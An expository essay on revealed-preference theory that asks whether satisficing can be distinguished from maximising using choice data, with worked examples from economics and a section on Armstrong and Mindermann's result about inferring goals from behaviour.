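# Telling maximising from satisficing when only the final choices can be seen

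## What separates a maximiser from a satisficer, and what does an observer see?

Maximising and satisficing are two procedures for choosing one option from several. A maximiser takes the option it ranks highest of all those on offer. A satisficer examines the options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. The distinction comes from economics, and psychologists and ecologists also use it. The two procedures often lead to the same choice, and an outside observer usually sees that choice but little of the search that led to it. Economists have done most of the research on whether such an observer can tell which procedure was used.

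Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, give the example of a traveller who wants a humorous, well-reviewed book that will last a whole flight and isn't by Dan Brown. A satisficer looks at one book at a time and buys the first that meets these requirements. If no book in the shop does, the satisficer buys the best of those seen. A maximiser looks at every book in the shop and buys the one that ranks highest. Both may well buy the same novel, and a cashier who sees only the purchase can't tell how many books the customer looked at.

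### The model

The menu, written A, is the set of options on offer in one choice. Aguiar and colleagues describe the satisficer who faces it by three things:

- a utility function u, which gives every option a number, higher for better, with no two options equal;
- a threshold u\*, the value at which an option counts as good enough (the literature also says aspiration level or reservation utility);
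- a search order, which runs through the menu from the option the chooser examines first to the one it would examine last.

The search order may differ from the order of display, since nothing stops a shopper from starting at the bottom shelf.

Let G be the set of options in menu A with u(x) ≥ u\*. The satisficer examines the options in its search order and takes the first one that belongs to G, without looking further. If G is empty, it takes the option in A with the highest u. Search order therefore determines the choice among the options in G, however far apart their values are, but has no effect when G is empty.

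Aguiar and colleagues hold u and u\* fixed and let the search order vary at random from one choice to the next. The traveller may go through the books alphabetically one day and by genre another, or the shop may move the thrillers to the front. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) describes another version, in which rankings differ across a population but everyone has the same threshold.

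Maximising is a limiting case of this model. If u\* lies above the value of every option, the satisficer finds nothing good enough, so it searches the whole menu and takes the best option. If only the best option reaches u\*, the satisficer again takes the best, but it stops as soon as it finds that option, so its search can be shorter than a maximiser's even though its choice is identical. If u\* is at or below the value of the worst option, the satisficer takes whatever it examines first.

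A small example makes this concrete. Options a, b and c are worth 10, 8 and 3 to the chooser, and the threshold is 6. Both a and b are good enough, and c is not. There are six possible search orders:

| Search order | What the satisficer examines | Satisficer takes | Maximiser takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | a | a |
| a, c, b | a | a | a |
| b, a, c | b | b | a |
| b, c, a | b | b | a |
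| c, a, b | c, then a | a | a |
| c, b, a | c, then b | b | a |

The satisficer chooses the same option as the maximiser in half of the orders. If a is not on the menu, the two agree in every order, because b is then both the best option and the only good enough one.

### Simon's proposal

The idea dates from 1955, when Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* challenged the "economic man" of standard theory. Economic man can attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently, and know either which outcome each action will bring or the probability of each outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a notion of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have.

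In chess, finding a good move takes far less computation than finding the best one. Simon estimated that a middle-game position has about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. When he worked through two such positions looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than a hundred lines in each.

In Simon's other example, the owner of a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The owner may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one comes, and in that situation needs a rule for when to accept. This was Simon's answer to the possible objection that simply dividing prices into acceptable and unacceptable ignores a rational owner's preference for $25,000 over $16,000.

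The model of the previous pages is tidier than Simon's account in several ways. His simplest payoff function has only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, whereas Aguiar and colleagues keep a full ranking and lay a threshold across it. He also expected the threshold to move, upwards when satisfactory options are easy to find and downwards when they are hard to find. And where the later model has its fallback, Simon had the chooser lower its threshold or look for further options until something satisfactory turned up. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, accordingly counts five building blocks: examination in sequence, an aspiration level, a stopping rule, and adjustments to both the aspiration level and the number of options the chooser is willing to explore. A fixed threshold drops the adjustments. That is a real loss, though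 an understandable one, since Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, report that there is still no generally accepted theory of how aspiration levels change. (Whether the threshold is a rule of thumb or a considered response to the cost of searching is a further question.)

Simon's most important remark for an outside observer is about chess. A player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking for another, but Simon thought it very hard to predict which mate the player would find, because no theory predicts the order in which people examine their options. Prediction is easier in the house sale, because the seller considers offers in the order that buyers arrive.

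### What satisficing is easily mistaken for

Someone who takes b when a was available looks as if they made a mistake. A maximiser can end up with b by examining all three options and misjudging a, but the satisficer valued b correctly at 8 and stopped without looking at a. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, point out that when search is incomplete, a person may choose one option over a better one because they are unaware of the better one, so the choice need not reveal a preference. In the example, an error-prone maximiser could even choose c, which the satisficer never takes while a or b is on the menu. Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing*, therefore treat full search with calculation errors as a rival explanation to test against satisficing.

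Indifference can also produce a mixture of a and b. A maximiser that values the two equally might toss a coin between them. The satisficer is not indifferent, since a is worth 10 to it and b is worth 8, but it stops searching when it finds either one. The lecture slides *Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017) give the example of a car buyer who stops at the first car with the right features, but would have found the same model for $1,000 less by looking at one more. The buyer would surely have preferred the lower price.

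The third confusion comes from psychology, where "maximiser" also names a type of person. In 2002 Barry Schwartz and colleagues introduced the Maximization Scale, a questionnaire on which people report how high their standards are, how widely they search for alternatives and how difficult they find it to decide. Psychologists have since disagreed about which of these belong to maximising. A score on such a scale describes a person's general tendencies, while the definitions used here describe how a chooser handles one menu. The same person may compare every available flight and then buy the first acceptable sandwich at the airport. High standards do not make someone a maximiser, since a person who stops at the first option to reach a very high threshold is satisficing, and neither procedure involves finding decisions unpleasant.

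### What the observer has to go on

An observer may have anything from a bare list of purchases to a film of the whole search. In rough order, from poorest to richest, the kinds of data are these:

1. One choice per menu. The observer knows what was on offer and what the chooser took, once for each menu: a from {a, b}, say, and b from {b, c}. Economists call this standard choice data.
2. Choice frequencies, or stochastic choice data. The observer knows how often the chooser takes each option from each menu over many repetitions, for instance a in 60 per cent of cases and b in 40. Aguiar and colleagues note that the repetitions may come from one individual or from many people pooled together. Pooling makes such data easier to come by, but it mixes differences in taste with differences in search.
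3. Choices under known display orders. The observer also knows where each option stood in the list or on the screen. This is a clue to the search order and no more than that, for the reason already given about the bottom shelf.
4. Choices among options of known value. Here the observer knows u without having to infer it from the choices. Caplin and colleagues arranged this by offering people sums of money in the form of written arithmetic, such as "four plus eight minus four". Anyone with enough patience can work out which option is worth most, so the observer can say outright that a given choice missed the best one.
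5. Provisional choices over time, or choice-process data. At every moment the observer knows what the chooser would take if it had to stop there. Dean imagines following a customer around a stereo shop and asking again and again which stereo the customer would buy right now. In the laboratory Caplin and colleagues let people change their selection whenever they liked and paid them for the one they held at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards. It therefore paid to keep the best option so far selected.
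6. A full search record. The observer knows which options the chooser looked at, and in what order. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, considers browsing histories as a source; eye tracking is another way of getting at what people looked at.

If a maximiser searches in the order b, c, a, its provisional choice goes from b to a. A record of provisional choices would therefore omit the look at c, but a full search record would include it.

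The ranking is only rough because an observer can have several of these kinds of knowledge at once. The values are facts about the options, so an observer can know them alongside any of the other records. Caplin and colleagues, for example, knew the values and also saw provisional choices. Other cases fall partway between the kinds. Giarlotta and Petralia describe models by Papi in which a satisficer goes through a series of menus, and the observer sees the whole series, only the first menu, or none of it.

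### Identification

When an observer has too little data to choose between explanations, more data of the same kind will help, unless that kind of data fits several explanations equally well. Identification is the question of whether even unlimited data of a given kind would single out one of the explanations under consideration.

Suppose an observer knows that options a, b and c are worth 10, 8 and 3 to a chooser, who is either a maximiser or a satisficer with a threshold of 6 that is equally likely to start with any option on the menu. On the menu {b, c}, both would take b every time, so no number of choices from that menu can tell them apart. On {a, b}, the maximiser always takes a and the satisficer takes it half the time, so more choices do help. Three choices of a in a row are only weak evidence for the maximiser, because the satisficer would produce that run one time in eight, but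 it would produce thirteen in a row only one time in 8,192.

Whether choices from {a, b} can distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser depends on which thresholds the observer considers. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 always chooses a from that pair, just as a maximiser does, so those choices can't tell the two apart. Choices among these three options also can't show that the original satisficer's threshold is 6, however many the observer sees, because every threshold above 3 and up to 8 leads to the same behaviour. The observer can learn only that the threshold lies in that range.

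Economists use the term "identified set" for all the explanations that fit the data. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (Epstein and Patel, 2024) works out this set for an analyst who knows how often people in a population choose each option but not their menus, meaning the options each person actually considers, which may be fewer than those on offer. The choice frequencies are for the whole population, so the difficulty is not a small sample. If the analyst assumes nothing about how menus arise, the identified set is large and almost any pattern of choices has an explanation. Each further assumption can shrink the set, but the conclusion then depends on whether that assumption is correct.

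An observer who sees final choices but does not know the search order faces the same trade-off. Economists have long known that when the data contain a single choice from each menu, the obstacle is identification, and collecting more menus does not remove it.

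## Can the two be told apart from final choices alone?

An observer who sees only one choice from each menu can't tell a satisficer from a maximiser. If the search order never changes, the satisficer makes exactly the choices that some maximiser would make. If the order can change freely from menu to menu, satisficing is consistent with any set of choices. Caplin and colleagues note that satisficing therefore has testable implications for such data only if the search order is assumed to be fixed, and that these are the same as the implications of maximising.

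### What all maximisers have in common

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) defines a choice function as a rule that assigns each menu one of its members. An observer who sees one choice per menu can have no more data than this, because the rule covers every menu.

If a maximiser takes x from a menu, it also takes x from any smaller menu that still contains x. Economists call this property contraction consistency. A maximising diner who takes the fish when the menu offers fish, steak and pasta should still take the fish when the kitchen runs out of pasta. The property holds because the best member of a set is also the best member of any subset that contains it. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, call the property "Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives".

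Conversely, any choice function with this property could belong to a maximiser. The maximiser's ranking starts with the option chosen from the full set, followed by the option chosen from those that remain, and so on until none are left. For any menu A, let x be its highest-ranked option. When x was ranked, no member of A had yet been removed, so the chooser took x from a menu that contained all of A. By contraction consistency, the chooser also takes x from A.

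Few choice functions satisfy contraction consistency. Four options form eleven menus of two or more, and there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 ways to choose one option from each menu. Only 24 of these satisfy the condition, one for each ranking of the four options. An observer who saw choices that satisfied it might well conclude that the chooser was a maximiser.

### A search order that never changes

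A satisficer's choices can be just as regular as a maximiser's. Suppose a satisficer examines every menu by going down the same list of all the options, skipping whatever is not on offer, and its threshold never changes. Rubinstein and Salant (2012) point out in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* that its choices are those of someone who maximises a new ranking. This ranking has the good-enough options at the top, in list order, and the other options below them in order of value.

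The proof has two cases:

- The menu contains at least one good-enough option. The satisficer takes the one that comes earliest on its list. The constructed ranking places that option above the other good-enough ones, because it comes earlier, and above everything else, because everything else falls short of the threshold.
- The menu contains no good-enough option. The satisficer examines the whole menu and takes the option with the highest value. The constructed ranking orders these options by value, so it has the same option on top.

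The satisficer therefore always takes the highest option in one fixed ranking, so its choices satisfy contraction consistency. Removing options it didn't take can't change which good-enough option it meets first or, if none is good enough, which option is best.

Every maximiser's choice function also belongs to some satisficer, because a satisficer whose threshold is above the value of every option is a maximiser. With four options, maximisers and fixed-order satisficers produce the same 24 choice functions. An observer who finds a violation of contraction consistency can reject both procedures, but no choice function is evidence for one over the other.

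### Mistaking search order for taste

Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 6 values a, b, c and d at 10, 8, 7 and 3, and always searches in the order c, b, a, d. Options a, b and c are good enough. The middle column of this table gives its choices from all eleven menus, and the right-hand column gives the choices it would make if it searched in the order a, b, c, d instead.

| Menus | Choice when searching c, b, a, d | Choice when searching a, b, c, d |
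|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c}, {a, c, d}, {a, c} | c | a |
| {b, c, d}, {b, c} | c | b |
| {a, b, d}, {a, b} | b | a |
| {a, d} | a | a |
| {b, d} | b | b |
| {c, d} | c | c |

An observer who sees the middle column and assumes a maximiser will infer the ranking c, b, a, d. This ranking places d correctly but reverses the order of the other three. The observer mistakes the chooser's habit of looking at c first for a preference for c.

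The mistake would matter to anyone who acted on the inferred ranking. Suppose the four options are lunches, and a canteen wants to keep only the one this customer likes best. It would keep c, which is worth 7 to the customer, and drop a, which is worth 10. The canteen could not detect the loss from its records, because the customer would keep taking c without complaint.

Predictions fail too, once the canteen rearranges the counter and the customer starts searching in the order a, b, c, d. The inferred ranking still predicts the middle column, but the customer now makes the choices in the right-hand column, so the prediction is wrong for eight of the eleven menus. It survives only where there is a single good-enough option for the customer to find. An observer who believed in maximising and knew nothing of the rearrangement would conclude that the customer's tastes had changed. (What an observer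 can learn from a known change in display order is a separate matter.)

The choices in the middle column could come from 120 different satisficers. The number of good-enough options can be anything from none to all four, and for each of these five possibilities, exactly 24 combinations of a value ranking and a search order lead to the observed choices. The 24 satisficers with no good-enough option always choose the best option available, as maximisers do. If all four options are good enough, the search order has to be c, b, a, d, but the value ranking can be anything. An observer who doesn't rule out satisficing therefore can't exclude any of the 24 possible value rankings, including the six in which d is the best.

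### A threshold that moves

Rubinstein and Salant's paper is about observers who want to know what is good for a person whose choices don't fit one ranking. In its main example, a person chooses repeatedly from menus made up of a, b and c, always presented in alphabetical order. The person's choices fit the ranking c, a, b, from best to worst, on Mondays and a, c, b on Fridays, so each day's choices satisfy contraction consistency. The observer wants to know whether this person prefers a or c.

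Suppose the person is a satisficer who goes through the options alphabetically and whose threshold may differ between the two days. On Mondays the person passes over a and b to take c. The search would have stopped earlier if a or b had been good enough, so both are below the Monday threshold, while c is above it and is the best of the three. When the Monday menu is {a, b}, neither option is good enough, so the person falls back on the better one. The person chooses a, so a is better than b, and the true ranking must be c, a, b. On Fridays the threshold is lower and a also reaches it, so the person takes a, which comes first.

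The same reasoning works for any number of options. In each ranking that the person displays, any option below the longest run from the top that agrees with the search order must have been below the threshold on that occasion, so everything ranked above it really is better. Rubinstein and Salant prove that if these inferences contradict one another, no satisficer with that search order could have made the choices. Otherwise, every ranking that respects the inferences remains possible. For instance, if the person took b from {a, b} on a Wednesday, that would refute the hypothesis, because it would imply that b is better than a. The actual choices also rule out a variant of satisficing in which a person who finds nothing good enough takes the last option examined, because that person would take b from {a, b} on Mondays.

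Knowing the search order doesn't always help this much. In the canteen example, the customer's displayed ranking and search order are both c, b, a, d, so the run from the top covers the whole ranking. With nothing below that run, the observer can infer nothing about the customer's tastes. The observer can learn so much from the Monday choices only because they go against alphabetical order.

The observer can also infer so much from them only by assuming satisficing. Rubinstein and Salant consider a different process, in which a person makes small errors of assessment that can swap two options only if they are neighbours in the true ranking. Such a person could display both the Monday and the Friday ranking whether the true order was c, a, b or a, c, b, so the observer still can't tell whether the person prefers a or c. A third possibility is a maximiser who likes c better on Mondays and a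 better on Fridays.

The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more cautious method, which counts one option as better than another only if the person ranks it higher on every occasion. It needs no theory of why the rankings differ. For the Monday and Friday choices, it places a and c above b and leaves the order of a and c open. But this caution doesn't help in the canteen example, where the observer sees only one ranking and, using this method, would accept all of it. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that meaningful inferences about welfare require assumptions about how preferences lead to behaviour, and the canteen example supports their conclusion.

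### A search order that can change freely

The argument so far has relied on a fixed search order. If the observer allows a different order for each menu, satisficing can explain any choice function. Suppose every option is good enough, and the option chosen from each menu was the first one the chooser examined. The model then accounts for every choice. Aguiar and colleagues prove this for choice frequencies in general, and one choice per menu is the special case in which every frequency is either 0 or 1.

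Someone who chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a cannot be a maximiser with a fixed ranking, but could be a satisficer who accepts all three options and happened to look first at a in the first pair, b in the second, and c in the third. The satisficer could have any of the six possible value rankings, because value doesn't affect the choice when every option is good enough. This explanation also doesn't predict the choice from {a, b, c}, which could be any of the three.

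Even if a satisficer can use only a few search orders, final choices still do not separate the two procedures. By the result for fixed orders, a satisficer with a constant threshold and two search orders makes the same choices as a maximiser who switches between two rankings. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's paper is about explanations of this kind, which use several rankings when one is not enough. An observer who accepts that a person may have two search orders has little reason to reject an explanation that gives someone two rankings.

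The observer therefore needs more information or a further restriction. If the observer can see the order in which options arrive, satisficing can be tested, using conditions that Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026) derive in *Decisions over Sequences*. *Satisficing Choice Procedures* (2012) treats observable, partly observable and unobservable search separately for the same reason. If the search order is unknown, the observer can instead restrict what may count as good enough.

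### Limiting how many options are good enough

A satisficing model with a free search order can explain any choices, because every option on the menu might be good enough. *Order-k Rationality* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2019) removes that possibility. Its model gives each menu S a number k(S), between 1 and the number of options in S. A chooser is order-k rational if a single ranking of the options places its choice from every menu S among the top k(S) options in S. If k(S) is 1 for every menu, the chooser is a maximiser. If k(S) is always the size of the menu, the model permits any choice.

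Suppose a satisficer counts an option as good enough if it is among the top k(S) on the menu, and the observer doesn't know the search order. The satisficer could examine any of those options first, so it could choose any of them, and it would never choose anything else.

This is a relative threshold, unlike the fixed threshold u\* used so far. But if a satisficer with a fixed threshold accepts m of all the options in the world (m ≥ 1), it always chooses one of the best m on the menu. The canteen customer accepts three of the four lunches, so they never choose worse than the third best.

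Suppose k(S) is 2 for every menu of two or more options. Choices from pairs can then be anything, since both members of a pair are in its top two. The cycle in which someone takes a over b, b over c, and c over a, which no maximiser could produce, is perfectly acceptable. So is taking a from {a, b, c} and b from {a, b}, which violates contraction consistency. Four choices from menus of three are enough to refute the model, however:

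- a from {a, b, c}
- b from {b, c, d}
- c from {a, c, d}
- d from {a, b, d}

Any ranking of the four options puts one of them last. The chooser picked that option from one of these menus, where it must rank third out of three. So no ranking places all four choices in the top two of their menus.

The standard test of maximising is the Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference (SARP). If a person chooses x from a menu that also contains y, x is revealed preferred to y. The axiom requires that these preferences never form a cycle, such as a over b, b over c, and c over a. Unlike contraction consistency, SARP is a complete test even when the observer has choices from only some of the menus.

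Order-k rationality weakens this condition. If someone with k(S) = 2 takes a from {a, b, c, d}, the observer can't conclude that a is better than b, since b may be the one option that is better than a. The observer can conclude only that at least two of b, c and d are worse than a. In general, if someone chooses x from a menu S with |S| options, at least |S| − k(S) of the others are worse than x, but the observer can't tell which. The weaker axiom requires that there be some way to specify that many worse options for every observed choice without creating a cycle. *Good Enough* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, calls this axiom k-SARP and proves that it holds exactly when the choices are order-k rational.

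A short procedure can check the axiom without trying every way of filling the gaps. It builds a ranking from the bottom up, starting with the options the person never chose. An option can be placed next if, on every menu S from which the person chose it, enough of the other options are already below it to put it in the top k(S). This step is repeated until no remaining option qualifies. The choices are order-k rational if every option has been placed; otherwise, they refute the model. In the example with four menus of three, the procedure fails at once because the person chose every option at least once, leaving none to put at the bottom.

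The procedure is about as fast as checking SARP, but some theories that sound equally simple are harder to test. For example, the economist Amartya Sen discussed a person who always takes the second-best option. Barberà and colleagues prove that testing this theory on choices from only some of the menus is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for doing it.

Final choices can even reveal some of the chooser's tastes under this model. Suppose k(S) is again 2, and a person takes a from {a, b, c, e} and b from {a, b, c, d}. If c were better than a, it would be the only option on the first menu that beat a, so a would be better than b. Both c and a would then beat b on the second menu, putting b in third place, which the model rules out. So a must be better than c, and the same argument with a and b exchanged shows that b is better than c too. The choices don't show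 whether a or b is better, but an observer still learns more than when every option might be good enough.

All of this depends on the choice of k. Barberà and colleagues intend the analyst to fix k before looking at the data, as part of the theory under test. An analyst who doesn't want to fix k in advance can find the smallest k that fits and use it to measure how far the choices are from maximising, but this measure can be badly misleading about the procedure. The canteen customer misses the best lunch whenever it shares a menu with b or c, yet gets k = 1, the value for exact maximising, because the choices fit a maximiser whose ranking differs from the customer's own.

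A relative threshold also assumes that the chooser has some idea of what the menu contains, since nobody could otherwise stop at the first option in its top fifth. Barberà and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a car buyer who knows which models and colours are affordable but not which dealers have them. The assumption is less plausible for a person in an unfamiliar shop. *Good Enough* offers another interpretation, closer to Simon's moving threshold. If the threshold shifts during an unobserved search, order-k rationality still applies, with k(S) set by the lowest level the threshold could fall to on that menu.

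A good fit does not show that the chooser is satisficing either. Barberà and colleagues prove that two other procedures lead to exactly the same choices. In one, a person considers at least |S| − k(S) + 1 options and takes the best of them. In the other, a person examines |S| − k(S) options as a sample and then takes the first later option that beats them all, or the best of the sample if none does. Every maximiser also passes the test, whatever the value of k. Order-k rationality makes a version of satisficing refutable from final choices, which is a gain over the model with free search orders, but final choices still cannot confirm that a person is satisficing.

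### Can any behaviour reveal both a goal and a procedure?

The canteen's mistake is one case of a general problem. A person's choices depend on both what they want and how they go about getting it, but an observer sees only the choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer can never separate the two from behaviour alone. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer a person's goals from what the person does.

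In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a policy, π, specifies what the person does in every situation. A reward function, R, represents the person's goals by giving a number to every action in every situation. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's reasoning, shortcuts and biases. The pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. The model assumes that the observer already knows π completely, so any remaining doubt doesn't come from a lack of data.

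The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward function. The proof is that one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it is given. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal.

An obvious reply is that this planner is a cheat, and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann take this reply seriously and measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They then consider three explanations that nobody would believe:

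- The person has no goals, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person's only goal at each moment is to do whatever π specifies, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person's goal is to avoid doing whatever π specifies, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three absurd explanations are easy to write down given a description of π, so they are only slightly longer than that description. No explanation can be much shorter than the description, because running the explanation's planner on its reward function generates π. The three are therefore among the simplest explanations available. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any explanation has a mirror image of about the same length, with the opposite goals and a planner that reverses them, so a preference for simplicity isn't enough to determine even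 whether a person is pursuing something or avoiding it.

These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. An artificial language could assign the shortest code to any explanation. The further claim that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. It seems plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann support it with qualitative arguments rather than a proof. A realistic planner would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number influences what somebody will pay for chocolate, and why it has less influence on what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, and change their minds, about which choices are irrational.

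Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about the goals or the planner that observation alone can't supply. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. On this account, that is possible only because people already share such assumptions.

The theorem lets the observer consider any planner, but the same problem arises when the only candidates are maximisers and satisficers. Limiting the candidates is itself an assumption about the planner, but it doesn't avoid the problem because a satisficer can do everything the proof requires. A satisficer with a very low threshold takes whatever it examines first, regardless of its values, so it is a planner that ignores the reward function. If its search order is unrestricted, it can produce any choice function from any value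 ranking.

Preferring the simpler explanation does no better in the narrow case. Explaining the canteen customer's choices as maximising takes one ranking (c, b, a, d), while the true explanation, satisficing, takes a value ranking, a search order and a threshold. An observer who preferred the shorter explanation would wrongly conclude that the customer maximises. The observer would also have no reason to prefer that explanation to another wrong one of about the same length, in which the customer takes whatever comes first in the order c, b, a, d.

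But the theorem does not show that the necessary assumptions must be strong or controversial. When Caplin and colleagues offered people sums of money, they assumed that people prefer more money to less. The choices alone could not establish this, since a person trying to lose money might make the same ones. But few people would object to the assumption, and it lets the observer say that someone who takes $8 when $10 is on offer has not chosen the best option. Similarly, an observer who assumes that the canteen customer's tastes stay the same when the counter is rearranged can use the rearrangement as evidence. The new choices would then rule out a maximiser with a fixed ranking, though not a sufficiently strange planner.

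## What do repeated choices from the same menu reveal?

A maximiser with a fixed ranking and no ties always chooses the same option from the same menu, but a satisficer may not, because its search order can change from day to day. If the choices vary, the observer can rule out that kind of maximiser. Concluding that the chooser is a satisficer takes further assumptions about how the search order varies, and Aguiar and colleagues work out what each assumption adds.

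In their example, options a and b are good enough and c is not. The six search orders have different probabilities:

| Search order | Probability | Satisficer takes |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/12 | a |
| a, c, b | 1/6 | a |
| b, a, c | 1/3 | b |
| b, c, a | 1/24 | b |
| c, a, b | 1/8 | a |
| c, b, a | 1/4 | b |

The satisficer takes a with probability 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/8 = 3/8, and b with probability 5/8. It never takes c, although it examines c first in 3/8 of cases. If a is worth 10 and b is worth 8, the satisficer takes the worse option more often because b tends to come earlier in the search.

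### Any frequencies fit if search is unrestricted

An observer who doesn't know how likely each search order is, and who lets these probabilities differ freely from menu to menu, can explain any choice frequencies as satisficing. As with single choices, the explanation is that every option is good enough, so the chooser takes the first one they see. Aguiar and colleagues match the frequencies by setting the total probability of the search orders that begin with each option equal to how often the chooser took that option.

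Suppose someone takes c from {a, b, c} 70 per cent of the time but never takes it from {b, c}. On this account, they start with c 70 per cent of the time on the larger menu and never on the smaller one. No choice frequencies could refute this account, so observing more choices wouldn't help.

### Full support and the two conditions

Aguiar and colleagues get a testable theory by assuming full support, meaning that every option on a menu has a nonzero chance of being examined first. A satisficer then sometimes takes each good-enough option from every menu that contains it, and never takes any other option when a good-enough one is available. If the observer has choice frequencies from every menu, the good-enough options are therefore exactly those the chooser sometimes takes from every menu on which they appear. These options form the always-chosen set, where "always" means on every menu that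 contains the option, not on every occasion.

Full support is a restrictive assumption. The canteen customer who always searches in the order c, b, a, d violates it, and an observer would learn no more from a thousand of his lunches at the same counter than from one. A shopper who enters the supermarket by the same door every week may violate it too.

With full support, satisficing has two consequences for the frequencies:

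- **The variation condition.** From any given menu, the chooser takes an option outside the always-chosen set either every time or never.
- **The cycle condition.** Let C(A) be the options that the chooser sometimes takes from menu A. Each of them counts as at least as good as everything else in A, and as strictly better than anything in A that the chooser never takes. If a chain of these comparisons leads from x to y, no menu may show y to be strictly better than x.

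The variation condition holds because choices in the model vary only with search order, which matters only among good-enough options. The cycle condition is the Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference, applied to the options that the chooser sometimes takes.

Aguiar and colleagues prove that these conditions are also sufficient, so any frequencies that meet both could come from a satisficer with full support. They do this by constructing one. Because there are no strict cycles, they can give the options outside the always-chosen set values that match the choices among them. They then place the options inside the set above these, in any order, and put the threshold between the two groups. The probabilities of the search orders come from the observed frequencies.

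A chooser who always takes a from {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}, but splits evenly between b and c when a is missing, violates the variation condition. Only a is in the always-chosen set. The even split suggests that b is good enough, but a satisficer who accepted b would sometimes see it first in {a, b, c} and take it.

For the cycle condition, suppose someone always takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from {a, b, c}. With full support, a satisficer who accepted all three options couldn't make these choices, because they would sometimes consider b first in {a, b} and take it. An option that is always chosen from a pair must be better than the other, so these choices imply a cycle in which a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a.

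The test cannot rule out satisficing when the chooser picks each option in every menu at least some of the time. Both conditions then hold automatically, because every option belongs to the always-chosen set and none goes permanently unchosen. In 2014, the economists Manzini and Mariotti proposed a model that always produces data of this kind. In it, a person with a fixed ranking notices each option with some probability and picks the best of those noticed. Aguiar and colleagues point out that data from such a person always fit satisficing too.

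### What an observer can recover

If the data cover every menu and meet both conditions, the observer can recover three parts of the model:

- the good-enough set;
- the ranking of the options that fall short of the threshold;
- for each menu, the chance that each good-enough option is the first good-enough one the chooser meets.

When a satisficer chooses from a menu of two good-enough options, the probability of choosing one is the probability of meeting it before the other. In the example with six search orders, the observer learns that b comes before a with probability 5/8.

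Repeated choices don't reveal how a satisficer ranks the options above the threshold, because differences in value there don't affect what the satisficer chooses. A shop may sell five copies of b for every three of a because customers tend to find b sooner, even if they don't prefer it. Suppose the canteen customer, who accepts a, b and c, starts to vary the search order. The observer can then establish that d is the worst of the four lunches, but still can't advise the canteen on which one to keep. This is still better than observing choices in a fixed order, from which the observer would have wrongly inferred that c was the best.

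To recover the good-enough set, Aguiar and colleagues also assume, as a convention, that at least one option reaches the threshold. But if the always-chosen set has only one member, the chooser could be a maximiser or a satisficer who accepts only that option, since both make the same choices. Frequencies can separate a satisficer from a maximiser with a strict ranking only if at least two options are good enough.

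An observer can sometimes compare thresholds without knowing their values. Boccardi Chalela (2016), in *What Can Be Learned from Observed Behavior?*, a thesis containing a later version of the same work, considers two satisficers who share a value ranking and the same search probabilities. The one with the larger always-chosen set has the lower threshold and does worse on average. In her example, three options are worth 1, 2 and 3. A satisficer with a threshold of 2.5 always gets 3, while one with a threshold of 1.5 gets 2 in 11/24 of cases and 3 in the rest, an average of about 2.54. The comparison fails if the two might search differently or rank the options differently.

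### One distribution of search orders for all menus

Full support alone lets the search probabilities change arbitrarily from menu to menu. A chooser could start with option a 20 per cent of the time on {a, b} and 70 per cent on {a, b, c}. This flexibility is hard to justify if a feature of the option itself draws attention, as when a book's bright pink cover catches the eye whatever is beside it.

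Aguiar and colleagues therefore consider a satisficer who draws a search order over all possible options from one fixed distribution, then follows it, skipping whatever isn't on the menu. An option is then never chosen more often when the menu grows, because an added option may come ahead of it but can't move it forward. Economists call this property regularity.

A fixed distribution also implies something stronger, called total monotonicity. Let p(a, D) be the frequency with which the chooser takes a from menu D. For every menu A and every option a in it, total monotonicity requires that

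f(a, A) = Σ (−1)^|D∖A| p(a, D) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all menus D that contain A, and |D∖A| is the number of options in D that are not in A. Menus with an even number of extra options therefore count positively and the others negatively.

Suppose there are four options, a, b, c and d, and the chooser takes a with frequency 0.20 from {a, b}, 0.19 from {a, b, c}, 0.19 from {a, b, d} and 0.17 from all four. Regularity holds, because the frequency falls each time the menu grows. But f(a, {a, b}) = 0.20 − 0.19 − 0.19 + 0.17 = −0.01, which violates total monotonicity because that condition requires f to be non-negative.

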